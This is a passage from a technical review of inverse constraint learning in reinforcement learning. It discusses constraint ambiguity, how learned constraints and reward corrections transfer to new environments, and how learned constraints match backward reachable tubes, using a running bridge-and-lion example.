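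Zhao and colleagues' method makes that kind of gap easier to see by returning a varied set of constraints instead of one. Each time it finds a constraint that reproduces the demonstrations, it looks for another that assigns different values to the same state-action pairs. For the optimal expert, the set could include both "no low bridge" and "no low bridge and no detour". From this disagreement, the user can see that the data do not determine whether the detour is forbidden. Agreement among the constraints is weaker evidence, since they all rely on the same assumed reward.

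Zhao and colleagues also question the usual practice of choosing the smallest constraint that fits the data. This narrows the choice, but the expert's real constraint may not be the smallest. Someone who knows the river can use information that is not in the data to choose among the constraints that fit.

### Using the constraint somewhere else

Gaps that are harmless in the original environment can matter in a new one. Yue and colleagues compare two ways of transferring safety knowledge to a new environment. One learns a cost function and enforces it as a constraint. The other learns a reward correction, a term added to the known reward to make the expert's behaviour optimal, as in the method of Hugessen and colleagues without the multiplier.

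Learning the correction appears to need less data than learning a constraint. The proven upper bound on the number of samples is smaller by a factor that includes 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra work of estimating the reward advantage. Both results are upper bounds, so they do not prove that learning a constraint must take more samples.

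In a new environment, the correction can fail as the penalty of 1.5 did earlier, when the safe route lost value and the penalty no longer outweighed the reward for breaking the rule. Yue and colleagues prove that a learned hard constraint does not fail this way, but only for state-action pairs that offer a forbidden gain in both environments. The second lion shows why this condition is necessary. The learned constraint allowed the detour because the expert had no reason to use it. If the high bridge closes, the detour becomes the best route that the constraint allows, and the agent will take it.

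The guarantee does not hold for soft constraints. The learned cost is then a matter of degree, and changes in the dynamics, but not in the reward, can offset it.

They tested both approaches on four grid worlds. A random action replaced the agent's choice 5% of the time in the original environments and 10% of the time in the new ones, where the reward at the goal also rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. The correction converged faster in the original environments but led to unsafe policies in the new ones. The learned constraint kept costs at zero, and the agent earned about as much as an expert. The test was hard for a correction of fixed size because the reward it had to outweigh grew up to 15-fold. Hugessen and colleagues propose a new multiplier for each task, which would let the penalty grow with the reward.

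### Where failure is already unavoidable

A learned constraint can also depend on the demonstrator's body or vehicle. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, distinguish the failure set, such as the states in which a car is touching a tree, from the larger set of states in which a crash has become unavoidable. Control theorists call this larger set a backward reachable tube. A car heading for a tree too fast to stop or turn is in the tube before it hits the tree.

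An expert who avoids the failure set must also avoid the tube, because entering the tube leads to failure. Avoiding the tube is also enough to avoid the failure set, because the tube contains it. The two rules therefore allow the same best policies, so we can't tell from safe demonstrations which rule the expert followed.

Qadri and colleagues then prove that constraint inference recovers the tube. They consider a classifier trained to separate the expert's states from those of an unconstrained learner, whose best possible output is

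ĉ(s) = log(learner's visits to s / expert's visits to s).

This is infinite at any state that the learner visits but the expert never does. The proof assumes that the learner visits every state and that the expert visits every state outside the tube. If the expert never visits some safe states, the classifier marks those states as well.

The low bridge has a lion on its third plank and allows no turning back, so the tube consists of the first three planks. The last three are harmless in themselves, but nobody can reach them without passing the lion, so the expert never visits them and the classifier forbids all six. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that full coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, and note that demonstrations of several tasks come closer to it.

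They tested the result on two versions of a simulated car, one with strong controls and one with weak controls. Each had to avoid a circular obstacle while a disturbance pushed it. When heading straight for the obstacle along one of the axes, the strong car can back away even against the largest disturbance, while the weak one is pushed forward. They ran the multi-task method of Kim and colleagues on about 200 demonstrations for each car, with varied starts and goals, and compared the learned constraints with tubes computed from the known obstacle. The constraints resembled the tubes, and the weak car's constraint was larger. The strong car's tube was almost the same as the obstacle. They suggest that researchers have often mistaken the learned constraint for the failure set because most earlier experiments used agile robots.

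An agile robot that uses a constraint learned from a clumsy one will stay out of places where it would have been safe. Wherever a more agile robot can't avoid a crash, a clumsy one can't either, so it has to keep out of those places anyway. A constraint learned from a moderately agile robot therefore wouldn't make a clumsy one too cautious, contrary to what Qadri and colleagues say.

They suggest that the failure set itself might be recovered by learning a constraint from each of several robots with different dynamics and forbidding only the states that every learned constraint forbids. On the low bridge, this would require travellers who can turn back. If some of them fished from the second plank, their demonstrations would show that the first two planks are safe and that the lion must be on one of the remaining four.
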